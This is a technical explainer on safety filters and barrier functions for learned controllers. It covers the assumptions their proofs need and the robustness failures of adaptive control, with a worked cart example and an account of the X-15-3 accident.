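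The lane-keeping barrier subtracts the stopping distance, the same correction that gives the cart's viability kernel. For a cart moving right, the barrier becomes h = 1 - x1 - x2²/3. Full braking gives h' = 0, so the filter always permits it.

Constraints that can each be satisfied alone may conflict when combined. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) warns that this can happen with a limit on the state and a limit on the input, leaving the joint quadratic program with no solution. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2022) considers the case where the actuators cannot deliver any command that satisfies two barriers. One remedy in that paper is to design each barrier as if the actuators were weaker than they are, which leaves room for a command that satisfies both.

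Conflicts between conditions can be rare. *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025) shows that two conditions on a drone can clash only when its thrust points exactly along the line to an obstacle. A suitable command moves the drone out of that state at once, but while the drone is in it, the filter has to relax one of the conditions. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that, for a family of upper and lower limits, some command always satisfies all the conditions, though that command may be arbitrarily large.

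### Three ways to a larger region

The cart's filter can allow only commands that keep the cart inside its small certified region. Other filters enlarge the region by computing more, either beforehand or while the machine runs.

| Filter | Computed beforehand | Computed at each step | Region | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov barrier | V and its edge value | One small quadratic program | The certified region | The region is often small |
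| Backup simulation | A backup controller and a small certified region | A simulated recovery, sometimes with a quadratic program | States from which this backup controller recovers in time | Results depend on the backup controller |
| Predictive control | A small invariant set where each plan must end | The best sequence of commands | States from which some sequence reaches that set in time | Heavy computation at each step |
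| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | A safety value for every point on a grid | A look-up, sometimes with a quadratic program | The viability kernel, up to grid error | The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables |

The certified region excludes the state where the cart is at the centre and moving at 1 metre per second, but simulating the backup controller from there for one second, with its command clipped at 1.5, proves that this state is safe. The cart gets no further than 0.39 metres from the centre and enters the certified region after 0.86 seconds.

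In the simplest version, which Schoellig and colleagues call model predictive shielding, the monitor works like the switch but tests the next state by simulating a recovery from it. The backup controller may be a neural network with no proof of safety. Hobbs and colleagues explain that if the backup controller fails to find a new safe recovery, the machine can follow the last one that passed the check.

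A smoother version applies barrier conditions to points along the simulated recovery. The filter must then calculate how each point would move if the present state changed, which adds n² equations to the simulation for n state variables. In a rotating-spacecraft example from Hobbs and colleagues, the filter checks 61 points over three seconds. According to *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, this method guarantees that the quadratic program has a solution, and a good backup controller brings the region close to the kernel in many practical problems. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues describe a racing drone that used such a filter to stay within a boundary at 100 kilometres per hour, with only its onboard computer.

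If the backup controller is poor, the safe region stays small however long the simulation runs. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (Chun, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) therefore improves the backup controller and its small backup region together before the machine runs. The method computes a larger set of states from which a new controller provably reaches the original backup region within the input limits. Under certain conditions, this set can serve as the new backup region. Terms in this field overlap, and *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) describes the simulation of a fixed backup controller as a predictive safety filter.

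Most authors use the term "predictive safety filter" for a filter that uses predictive control to plan a new recovery at each step. The filter searches for a sequence of commands that respects every constraint and ends in a small invariant set, with the first command as close as possible to the learned controller's. The machine carries out only the first command before the filter plans again, so it may never enter the set where the plans end.

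The old plan guarantees that a new one exists. After the machine carries out the first command, the rest of the plan still leads to the final set, and adding one command that keeps the machine in that set makes a new full-length plan. However, a disturbance can push the machine to a state with no valid plan. Designers often handle this by heavily penalizing constraint violations instead of forbidding them, so the filter always returns a command but no longer guarantees safety. For linear models with linear constraints, the search for a plan is a quadratic program with one stage per step of the plan. For nonlinear models, the search is a non-convex problem, and the main difficulty is solving it reliably in real time.

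**Hamilton-Jacobi reachability** assigns each state a number that measures how close the machine must come to breaking a constraint, even if it uses the best possible commands from then on. The states where this number is non-negative form the viability kernel. A program computes the numbers on a grid by working backwards in time. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six state variables.

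The basic filter built on this function switches to the best safe command near the edge of the kernel, so it can chatter. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) explains that the filter has to wait until then because controllers derived from the function do not let the safety value fall. A modified version of the function lets the value fall far from the edge, as a barrier function does. Where the original function is smooth, it is a valid barrier function, so a quadratic program can correct commands gradually while keeping the largest possible safe region.

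### The filters on the same pendulum

Wabersich and colleagues compared the methods in simulation on an inverted pendulum with a weak motor. For six seconds the proposed command was full torque, changing direction every two seconds, and then an ordinary stabilising controller took over. All the filters kept the pendulum within its limits.

On a two-variable pendulum, the safe region mattered as much as the type of filter. A switch based on a Lyapunov function had a small region and made the motor chatter. Reachability gave a much larger region and less chatter after about a minute of computation on a laptop, though a system with two variables is the easiest case for its grid-based method. The barrier filter removed the chatter, but its region was smaller than reachability's. A predictive filter that planned 20 steps ahead had a large region and smooth commands, and it changed the proposed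 command least in total, but it needed several orders of magnitude more computation at each step. When it planned only two steps ahead, it changed the command more than any other filter.

### What the filters have in common

Hsu and colleagues prove one theorem that covers the switch and all these filters. They divide a filter into a fallback controller, a monitor and an intervention rule. The monitor may approve a command only if the fallback could keep the machine safe forever from the next state. Whenever the fallback's own command passes this check, the intervention rule must send a command that passes too. If the machine starts in a state where the fallback's command passes, it stays safe whatever the learned controller proposes.

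A barrier filter's implicit fallback is the command that raises h fastest, which nobody has to program. If this command does not satisfy the condition, no command does. The theorem thus explains why hand-drawn barriers fail. It does not provide a fallback or a monitor for a new machine, and finding these is still the hard part.

Hsu and colleagues also show that if a perfect filter blocked only the commands that take the machine out of the viability kernel, the best controller behind it would perform as well as the best controller designed for safety and performance together. Engineers could then train the learned controller for its task alone.

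This result applies to the best controller that could be used with the filter. For a given learned controller, intervening before the last safe moment can mean less correction in total. Wabersich and colleagues computed an ideal filter for their pendulum that was given every future command in advance. It overrode the proposed commands early on, and from 1.8 seconds onwards it could pass them all through unchanged. In total, it changed the commands far less than any of the practical filters, which received them one at a time.

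## What must be true for the guarantee to hold?

Every method described so far, from the simple switch to predictive control, comes with a proof that the machine never leaves its safe region. Each proof depends on assumptions about the machine, its sensors and its software, and each assumption is used at a particular step.

| Premise | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| The model is right, up to a stated error | Calculating how V changes from the state and the command |
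| The state is known | Calculating V itself and the backup controller's command |
| The actuators deliver the command | Putting the backup command into the formula for V' |
| Checks and responses arrive on time | Limiting how far V can rise before the backup controller acts |
| The machine starts inside the region | The first step, where V is at or below its edge value |
| The constraint set captures the harm | The last step, from "never leaves the region" to "safe" |
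| The monitor and backup controller run as designed | Every step that describes their actions |

### A model with a bounded error

One remedy for the gap between machine and model is a more detailed model, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that a complex model can turn out less accurate than the simpler one it replaces. The other remedy is to keep the simple model and add an unknown term with a known limit. For the cart, this term is a disturbance w in the acceleration, e.g. from friction or a slight tilt of the track:

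x2' = u + w

Under the backup controller, V then changes at the rate

V' = -(x1² + x2²) + (x1 + x2)·w

The first term lowers V and the second may raise it. On the edge, where V = 0.25, x1² + x2² is at least 0.146 and |x1 + x2| is at most 0.707. V therefore still falls everywhere on the edge if

|w| < 0.146 / 0.707 ≈ 0.207

This is roughly equal to the pull of gravity along a track tilted by 1.2 degrees. The bound is sufficient but not exact, because the two extremes occur at different points on the edge of the safe region. Checking the edge point by point gives a limit of about 0.28.

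The same disturbance matters more nearer the centre, because the first term shrinks with the square of the distance and the second only in proportion to it. If |w| can reach 0.2, V is certain to fall only while it is above about 0.127. The return level in the earlier example was 0.117, which is below that threshold, so the cart stays in its region but the proof no longer ensures that the learned controller will regain control.

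In discrete time, the argument is shorter. Suppose that at every state in the region

V(next) ≤ (1 - κ)·V + v

where κ is between 0 and 1 and v is the most that a disturbance can add to V in one step. If V ≤ ρ and v ≤ κρ, then

V(next) ≤ (1 - κ)·ρ + κ·ρ = ρ

so the machine never leaves the set V ≤ ρ. Applying the inequality t times also shows that V(t) is at most (1 - κ)^t·V(0) + v/κ. The influence of the starting state fades, and what remains is at most v/κ.

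With steps of 10 ms, the cart's backup controller lowers V by at least about 0.59% per step, so κρ is about 0.00146. The disturbance adds at most 0.707·|w|·0.01, which equals κρ at |w| ≈ 0.207, the same limit as before. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) states the result in a form that covers neural network controllers. As in the undisturbed case, the next state must also lie in the checked box. The inequality must now hold for every pair of state and disturbance, so the disturbance becomes an extra input to the proof.

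A designer can remove model errors that are known in advance. For the pendulum comparison, Wabersich and colleagues derived V from a linear approximation, then used numerical optimisation to confirm that the region was still invariant under the full nonlinear equations.

A barrier filter can allow for the disturbance by enforcing its condition for every possible w. Hobbs and colleagues show that checking the corners is enough if the possible disturbances form a shape with flat sides. For the cart, the two corners are the largest push in each direction. In the earlier filter example with α = 10, allowing for |w| ≤ 0.1 lowers the largest permitted acceleration from 0.26 to 0.16.

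### Safety in a slightly larger region

A filter designed without such an allowance may still give some protection. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, call a region input-to-state safe if a slightly larger region is forward invariant. The enlargement depends on the size of the disturbance and is zero when there is no disturbance. "Input" here means the disturbance, not the command, which is why *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (2021) uses "disturbance-to-state safety" instead.

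For the cart, the disturbance can lower h' by at most |x1 + x2|·|w|. Once h is negative, the filter's condition requires h to rise at a rate of at least α·|h|, so the cart can drift outwards only until this rate offsets the disturbance. With |w| up to 0.1, V can reach about 0.257 if α = 10 and about 0.288 if α = 2. A filter with a smaller α intervenes earlier inside the region but pulls the cart back less strongly outside it.

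The drift is harmless here because the larger region still reaches only 0.54 metres from the centre. The same drift would be a violation if the certified region touched the end of the permitted track. Kolathaya and Ames mention lane-keeping systems in which small sensing errors took the car out of narrow lanes. Engineers usually add a buffer in such cases, and input-to-state safety lets them calculate how large it must be.

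A controller that is safe without disturbances may not limit how far a disturbance can push the system out of the safe region. Kolathaya and Ames give the example x' = -x + x²·u, with the safety limit x ≤ 2. The command u = 0 is safe because x then decays towards zero. But if a disturbance adds 1 to the command, x rises from 2 without bound, because the disturbance is multiplied by x² while the term that reduces x grows only in proportion to x. They instead use the command u = -x², which is strongest where the disturbance has the most effect and keeps x below 2 + d²/4 for any disturbance of size up to d.

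### When the state is only an estimate

The monitor calculates V from an estimate of the state, and the true V may be higher. Suppose the estimate's error, taken over position and velocity together, has length at most 0.05. The square root of V is a norm, i.e. a way of measuring length, so it obeys the triangle inequality:

√V(true) ≤ √V(estimate) + √V(error)

The last term is at most about 0.065. The true √V must stay at or below 0.5, so the estimated √V must stay at or below 0.435. This lowers the trigger from 0.25 to about 0.189, before any allowance for the time between checks.

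The backup controller uses the same estimate, so its command is also slightly wrong. For the cart, the command u = -(x1 + 2·x2) can be off by up to 0.112, which has the same effect as a disturbance of that size. The cart can tolerate a total disturbance of 0.207 at the edge, so this error leaves 0.095 for everything else.

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) treats estimation errors in general this way. It adds to the barrier condition a term that grows with the command's influence on h. The original region then stays invariant if the errors are small, and an enlarged region stays invariant if they are larger. The designer can build the filter without knowing the size of the error, and needs it only to calculate which region is safe. However, the result that any ordinary barrier function can be strengthened this way assumes no actuator limits.

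A stricter approach requires one command that is safe for every state consistent with the estimate. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) introduced this condition. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) combined it with simulated recoveries and tested it on a Segway that estimated its state with an onboard stereo camera. Nanayakkara and colleagues object that there may be no function that meets the stricter condition, even when an ordinary barrier function exists.

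van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, deal with limited actuators and an uncertain state together. Their filter simulates the backup controller's recovery from the estimated state and surrounds the predicted path with an envelope that contains the true path. If the whole envelope is safe, so is the machine, and they prove that a permitted command always exists. The proof requires a known bound on the measurement noise and an estimator with a known error bound. It also assumes that the model is exact. Their related work allows for model error but assumes that the state is known perfectly, so neither result covers a machine with both problems.

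### Actuators and timing

If the motor delivers only a fraction k of each command, the backup controller's formula becomes

V' = -k·x1² + 3·(1 - k)·x1·x2 - (2·k - 1)·x2²

This is negative at every state other than the target as long as k is above about 0.68. The cart's certificate therefore still holds if the motor loses almost a third of its force, but at that point no margin remains for disturbances or estimation errors. No such margin can cover a complete motor failure. Engineers usually allow for partial losses by designing the backup controller for a weaker actuator than the real one.

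The trigger level has to include a margin for the time between checks, and late responses use up that margin. Kolathaya and Ames report that delays in sensing and actuation caused collisions in earlier work that used barrier functions on flying robots.

### The starting state

The proof assumes that the system starts inside the safe region, where V is at or below its edge value. The guarantee doesn't cover states outside this region, and from some of them no controller can prevent a violation. The monitor should therefore check V before it enables the learned controller, and again after every restart or unexpected disturbance.

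A Lyapunov function helps here if V also decreases some way outside the edge of the region. For the cart with a clipped command, it does so up to a level of about 0.96. If a knock takes the cart to V = 0.5, the cart returns to the region and never gets further than 0.71 metres from the centre. Hobbs and colleagues recommend this kind of design and note that two nested sublevel sets of one Lyapunov function provide it automatically.

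### Does the constraint set capture the harm?

Invariance keeps the cart within 1 metre of the centre. If someone leaves a box on the track at 0.4 metres, the cart can hit it without leaving the certified region. The mathematics is still correct, but the constraint set no longer excludes everything people want to avoid.

A safe recovery can also cause harm. Hobbs and colleagues describe the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which rolls the aircraft level and pulls up when it is about to hit the ground. The system's requirements, in order of priority, are to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. For example, it must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could endanger both aircraft, or during landing, when the aircraft is supposed to approach the ground.

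When each constraint has its own monitor, a recovery that satisfies one constraint may violate another. In one design that Hobbs and colleagues discuss, the system deals with the most critical threat first, as a pilot would. An aircraft may then avoid the ground by entering airspace it was supposed to stay out of. A combined monitor can look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both constraints, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

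### Who checks the monitor?

A guarantee that holds for any learned controller requires proof that the monitor and the backup controller work correctly, not proof about the learned controller itself. Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" and point out that adding a second monitor only repeats the problem. Supporters of the Simplex architecture respond by keeping the switching logic and the backup controller simple enough to verify.

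Even correct software can act on bad data. If the F-16's inertial navigation failed, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. A separate monitor therefore looks for failed or outdated sensor signals, and the system must not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed. This prevents a harmful intervention but leaves the pilot without protection while the fault lasts.

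Engineers can verify components separately by using assume-guarantee contracts. Each contract states what a component guarantees if its inputs meet certain assumptions, and each component's guarantee must satisfy the next component's assumptions. For the cart, the state estimator would guarantee an error below 0.05, and the monitor's contract would assume that bound. A change to the estimator that raises the error to 0.08 would then violate a documented contract, even if the monitor is unchanged.

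### Margins add up

The cart's trigger level has to allow for all these imperfections at once. Each row of the table adds one to those above it.

| Allowance added | Trigger level | Share of the certified area |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every 10 ms | 0.234 | 94% |
| A takeover that needs 20 ms | 0.202 | 81% |
| A disturbance of up to 0.095 | 0.200 | 80% |
| A state error of up to 0.05 | 0.146 | 58% |

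The disturbance hardly changes the trigger because it has little time to act before the backup controller takes over. It mainly affects this controller, which must overcome both the disturbance and the estimation error at the edge of the safe region. With all four allowances, the learned controller is permitted to operate in about 10% of the states from which the cart can still avoid a violation.

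Margins in the control law also make the controller more conservative. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that can be read as a vehicle approaching an obstacle, where the distance must be at least as large as the speed. The controller normally brings the vehicle to rest at a distance of 1, but a disturbance that swings between -3 and 3 repeatedly pushes it out of the safe set. With a constant braking term of 1, the vehicle leaves the safe set by at most 2.25 and, if there is no disturbance, stops at a distance of 2. A term of 10 reduces the 2.25 to 0.225 but increases the stopping distance to 11. Alan and colleagues therefore make the extra term depend on h, so that it is strong near the edge of the safe set and weak elsewhere, and apply this method to a cruise controller for a heavy truck.

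Too much caution can also lead people to remove the protection. During development of the F-16 system, one pilot indicated that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn it off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded from the results that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Pilots can also select a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, which gives them less protection.

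### Disturbances beyond the bound

The cart's proof assumes |w| ≤ 0.207 and does not cover larger disturbances. Under the backup controller, a steady push of 0.5 makes the cart settle 0.5 metres from the centre, which is outside the certified region but still on the permitted track. A steady push of 1.2 makes it settle at 1.2 metres, well past the limit. The certificate does not distinguish between these two cases. *Barrier States Theory for Safety-Critical Multi-Objective Control* (2023) likewise notes that safety may be lost once a disturbance is large enough to violate its condition.

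Input-to-state safety can be extended to disturbances of any size, but Kolathaya and Ames find this global version less interesting because a large disturbance gives a large invariant set, which may reach far into the unsafe states. A fixed bound also poorly describes some errors, such as neglected motor dynamics whose effect depends on the command. These errors are especially troublesome for controllers that adjust their own parameters.

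If no firm bound is available, engineers can use a probabilistic guarantee, but its meaning depends on what is random. Van Wijk and colleagues distinguish methods in which random noise acts on the system itself from one in which the motion is deterministic and only the measurements are random. In the first case, the probability is taken over the noise during a run. In the second, it is the probability that the error bound on the estimate holds. When engineers learn the model's error from data, the probability may instead be taken over the data sets they could have collected. With an unlucky data set, the bound may be wrong on every run.

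The guarantee also depends on how long the machine runs. Suppose a monitor running 100 times a second has a 99.99% chance of keeping the machine safe at each step. If the steps are independent, the expected time to the first violation is 100 seconds. Hobbs and colleagues cite the commercial aviation standard for an "extremely improbable" failure, a probability of one in a billion, which they relate to flight hours. If we add up the risk of each step, the chance of failure per step would have to be below about 3 in 10^15 to guarantee that standard for an hour.

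## Does the proof survive when the controller adjusts its own parameters?

The cart's backup controller multiplies position and velocity by fixed numbers, called gains, which its designer chose from a known model. An adaptive controller changes its gains while it runs because part of the model is unknown or varies, such as the weight of a load or the effectiveness of an aircraft's control surfaces in thin air. A Lyapunov function can certify such a controller if it also includes a term for the error in the adjusted parameter. The proof is then easy to write down but has much less margin than the cart's.

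### A proof with an unknown number in it

Take a system with a single state,

x' = a·x + u

where a is a constant that the designer does not know. If a is positive, x runs away from zero when left alone. With a known, the command u = -(a + k)·x would give x' = -k·x, which decays for any positive k. The adaptive controller puts an adjustable estimate θ in place of a:

u = -(θ + k)·x
θ' = γ·x²

The estimate rises as long as x is away from zero, and the constant γ sets how fast. The Lyapunov function adds the squared error of the estimate to the squared state:

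V = x²/2 + (θ - a)²/(2γ)

The first term changes at the rate (a - θ - k)·x² and the second at the rate (θ - a)·x². The unknown a cancels in the sum, which leaves

V' = -k·x²

So V never rises, and both x and θ stay bounded whatever the value of a. It also follows that x tends to zero. But θ need not tend to a, because it settles at whatever value it has reached as x approaches zero. If a = 1, k = 1 and γ = 100, and the system starts at x = 0.5 and θ = 0, then θ ends at 5.

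A monitor cannot use this V as it uses the cart's. V contains a, so nobody can compute its present value. What the designer gets is a bound worked out in advance. If the estimate starts within d of the true value, then x² ≤ 2·V(0), and therefore

|x| ≤ √(x0² + d²/γ)

Suppose that |x| must not exceed 1, x starts at 0.5, and a lies between -2 and 2. If θ starts at 0, d is 2. For γ = 4 the bound on |x| is 1.12, which exceeds the limit, but for γ = 100 it is 0.54. Going by this formula alone, a designer would make adaptation as fast as possible.

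### Drift, and a gain that is too high

Unlike the cart's certificate, this one leaves no margin for disturbances. V' is zero wherever x is zero, no matter how wrong θ is. Adding a disturbance w to x' changes V' to -k·x² + x·w, which is positive when x is small and has the same sign as w. Every sublevel set of V has such points on its edge, so the proof fails under any persistent disturbance, however weak.

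Measurement noise does its damage through θ. If the sensor reads x + n, the estimate rises at the rate γ·(x + n)². A square is never negative, so θ can go up but never down, and at x = 0

V' = (θ - a)·n²

which is positive once θ exceeds a. Engineers call this parameter drift. In the one-state model it is harmless, since a higher gain θ + k only makes x decay faster. Real actuators respond late, though, and a late correction with a high gain overshoots.

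Let a = 1, and let the command pass through two actuator lags of 0.1 seconds each, which the designer neglected. For a fixed gain K = θ + k, the solutions behave like e^(st), where s solves

s³ + 19·s² + 80·s + 100·(K - 1) = 0

The loop's modes all decay only if K is between 1 and 16.2. The upper limit comes from the condition 19·80 > 100·(K - 1). Above it, the loop oscillates about 1.4 times a second with growing amplitude.

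With γ = 4, the gain in this loop settles below 3. Sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 then raises it by at least 0.0004 per second on average, so it passes 16.2 in less than ten hours. For most of that time x stays close to zero, and somebody watching only x would see nothing wrong. The design with γ = 100 has the better bound but fails sooner, even without noise. In a numerical simulation, the initial correction alone drives the gain past 16.2 within about three seconds.

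Nguyen's *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited* gives an example of drift without noise. Under a slowly fading disturbance, the state shrinks towards zero while the gain grows without limit. By time 5,000, the state is about 0.03 and the gain is 188. Nguyen also shows that the delay a standard adaptive controller can tolerate shrinks to zero as γ grows. In one simulation, a delay of 2 milliseconds made the loop unstable.

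### The counterexample of Rohrs and colleagues

At the end of the 1970s, several groups proved that adaptive controllers of this family are stable. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues concluded in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982) that none of the algorithms they had examined could be used with confidence in practice. They corrected errors in some of their simulation results in a second report, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983), but kept their conclusion. The second report contains the example that control engineers still use as a test.

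The designer believes that the system is y' = -y + 2u. In fact the command first passes through fast dynamics that the designer left out, so that the full system is, in the engineers' notation,

2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The neglected part dies out in a fraction of a second. The controller sends u = ky·y + kr·r, where r is the command signal, and adjusts both gains so that y follows a reference model, ym' = -3·ym + 3·r. It starts with ky = -0.65 and kr = 1.14. With fixed gains, the loop would be stable until ky reached about -17, so the starting gains are far from instability.

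| Command signal r | Disturbance added to the output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85·sin(16.1t) | None | Output and gains grow steadily, then the loop becomes unstable |
| 0.3 + 2·sin(8t) | None | No instability |
| 2 | 0.5·sin(16.1t) | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5·sin(8t) | Output appears to settle, ky drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | Constant 3 | Output settles for a long time with an error, then unstable |

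At 16.1 radians per second the system's response lags by half a cycle. Corrections then arrive with the wrong sign and amplify the oscillation they were meant to damp, while the adaptation keeps raising the gain. The designer can avoid this by keeping such frequencies out of the command. The disturbances in the last two rows are a worse problem because the designer doesn't choose them. They keep the error from quite reaching zero, so the gain keeps growing until the loop fails. A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the part of the disturbance that remains in the output. The drift in the one-state example follows the same rule, since γ·n² accumulates there.

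### What the replies conceded

The stability theorems are correct, but they assume that the designer knows the system's relative degree, which is roughly the number of stages of lag between command and output. Rohrs and colleagues acknowledge that their system has three and their controller was built for one. They object that no real machine meets the assumption, because every machine has some fast dynamics that the model omits. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) agree on this point. The technical property on which the proofs rest can disappear when the system contains small neglected time constants.

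Researchers disagreed about how much this counts against adaptive control in general. Åström (1984), in *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control*, traced the trouble to disturbances interacting with the neglected dynamics and found that persistent excitation plays a major role. A signal is persistently exciting if it varies enough to determine the unknown parameters. Without persistent excitation, as in the one-state example once x is near zero, the data do not determine θ, and any small error can shift it. Nguyen adds that a different starting gain or command frequency can make the counterexample stable. That is true of the first row of the table, but those changes do not prevent the slow drift in the last two rows.

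In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive algorithms, but he thinks practitioners had good reason to distrust them. Several methods had failed through unexpected instabilities, and he holds that engineers need an explanation and a remedy for each failure before they can trust the technology.

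### Repairs

The repairs limit how far the parameters can move or pull them back. On the one-state system they look like this:

| Repair | Change to θ' = γ·x² | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | No update while the measured x is smaller than the noise | x may stay anywhere inside the dead zone |
| Projection | θ stops at a chosen maximum | The designer must know a range for a |
| Leakage | θ' = γ·(x² - σ·θ), with a small σ > 0 | x may no longer settle at zero |

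Projection fits the Lyapunov proof best. If a is at most 2, we can stop θ at 2. At that limit, θ - a is not negative, so holding θ still instead of letting it rise cannot raise V', and V' ≤ -k·x² still holds. With k = 1, the gain never exceeds 3, well below the 16.2 at which the lags make the loop unstable.

Leakage needs no such range. It gives V' ≤ -k·x² - (σ/2)·(θ - a)² + σ·a²/2, which is negative whenever the error in θ is large, so noise can no longer push θ up forever. But the leak also pulls θ away from a correct estimate. With a = 2, k = 1 and σ = 0.01, x comes to rest at 0.1 instead of 0, because θ stays high enough only while x is nonzero. A variant called e-modification makes the leak proportional to the size of x, so that it weakens as x approaches 0.

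Nguyen reports that leakage, e-modification and his own method can all stabilise Rohrs and colleagues' system if the pull on the parameters is strong enough. The designer finds that strength by trial and error for the first two, but can calculate it for Nguyen's method, at least in the limit of very fast adaptation and for linear systems. The method again reduces accuracy, and at the setting Nguyen chooses, the output settles about 10% short of a constant command. He also cautions that these repairs do not remove the problem entirely if the nature of the uncertainty is not completely known. The proof failed for Rohrs and colleagues' system because of unmodelled dynamics, and a repaired proof still needs some limit on them.

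### The loss of the X-15-3

The most serious failure of adaptive control came long before these proofs existed. The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew from the edge of space back into dense air, where the same movement of a control surface has a far greater effect. The third X-15 carried an adaptive control system, the MH-96. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the system raised each gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and then held the oscillation below a preset size. The designers had no Lyapunov function or other proof of stability for this rule.

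It flew 65 times, and pilots preferred it for flights out of the atmosphere. But the gain often missed its target. During re-entry, play in the mechanical linkage could hide the onset of oscillation, so the gain stayed at its maximum while the air grew denser. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because pitch commands had used up all the movement of the tail surfaces, which also controlled roll.

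On 15 November 1967 the aircraft broke up and killed its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | Launch from a B-52 |
| 10:31:07 | The motor of an experiment starts arcing and disturbs the electrical system for almost three minutes |
| 10:31:40 | Adams begins a wing-rocking manoeuvre, and a slow drift in heading follows |
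| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 starts to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

Analysts agree about the oscillation in the dive but disagree about how much the adaptive controller contributed to the accident. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky give the controller a central role. They simulated the aircraft and its MH-96 controller, representing the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the tail surfaces. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, left its course near the top of its climb and went into a spin, and the gains began to oscillate. On their reading, the fault changed the aircraft so much that the MH-96 could no longer reach adequate gains. They then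 replaced it with a controller designed by Lyapunov methods, which limits its own parameters and allows for the limited travel of the control surfaces. With this controller, the simulated aircraft completed the flight despite the same fault, and they concluded that such a controller would have made every X-15 flight safe.

That claim goes further than the simulation can support. The 80% loss is an assumption, and the researchers worked from the radio transcript because they had no flight recordings. Their model did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or Adams's recovery from the spin. The new controller also used more measurements and was built on a better fixed controller, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the proof contributed. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky are more careful in a later version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), where they write that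 the interplay of controller and aircraft "might have led to" the instability.

In a later NASA review, *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) used reconstructed flight data, examined failures in electrical power, flight control and instruments together, and identified a wider range of causes. They say the underlying cause was that managers did not require tests of the experiment's equipment under flight conditions. They say the immediate cause was that neither the aircraft's systems nor ground control warned Adams that his controls and data might be unreliable. Ground control was still telling him he was in good shape 36 seconds before he reported the spin. His main attitude display also had two modes, and he probably misread one as the other.

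But they attribute the destruction of the aircraft to the loads from its oscillation, and they list the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor. NASA (2015) adds that the oscillation prevented the aircraft from pulling out of the dive. This account seems better supported, since it rests on more data and explains the pilot's actions as well as the aircraft's behavior. On this account, the arcing motor and what Adams was not told started the accident, and the adaptive controller made it unsurvivable. A stability proof for the MH-96 might have helped in the last 20 seconds, but it would not have fixed the problem with the display.

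NASA drew on the review for its Space Launch System rocket. A fixed-gain controller provides the basic control, and a simple adaptive part strengthens the response when the error is large and weakens it when unwanted oscillation appears. In 2013 NASA tested the software on an F/A-18 fighter in more than 100 simulated rocket trajectories.

### A certificate without the unknown parameter

Barshi and colleagues think that the final oscillation would probably not have occurred if Adams had switched off the MH-96 when he took manual control. A Simplex monitor makes that kind of handover automatic, and for this purpose it needs a backup controller whose V contains no unknown. The one-state system has one. The fixed command u = -3·x gives

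x' = (a - 3)·x

and with V = x²/2, V' is at most -x² for every a between -2 and 2. The monitor can compute this V from x alone. Suppose the actuator can deliver at most 3 in either direction. Then V' never exceeds 5 inside the limit |x| ≤ 1, so with checks every 10 ms the trigger level is 0.5 - 0.05 = 0.45, or |x| of about 0.95. The adaptive controller may drift as it likes up to that point. To cover the two actuator lags as well, the designer would have to add them to the state and find a V for all three variables.

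A safety filter can keep the adaptive V instead. Its barrier function is then

h = (1 - x²)/2 - (θ - a)²/(2γ)

The filter cannot compute h either, so it must leave a margin for the largest possible error in θ. With an error of up to 2 and γ = 100, the machine may start anywhere up to |x| = 0.98. With γ = 4, the margin takes up the whole region, and the machine can start only at x = 0. Faster adaptation (larger γ) therefore helps here as it did with the earlier bound, and the barrier needs the same protection against neglected lags.

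If a single gain of 3 works for every possible value of a, the machine needs adaptation only to perform better, not to be safe. The problem is harder when the range of a is too wide for any one fixed controller. Designers can then prepare several fixed controllers and choose among them while the machine runs, or use data to narrow the range before making the controller's task more demanding.

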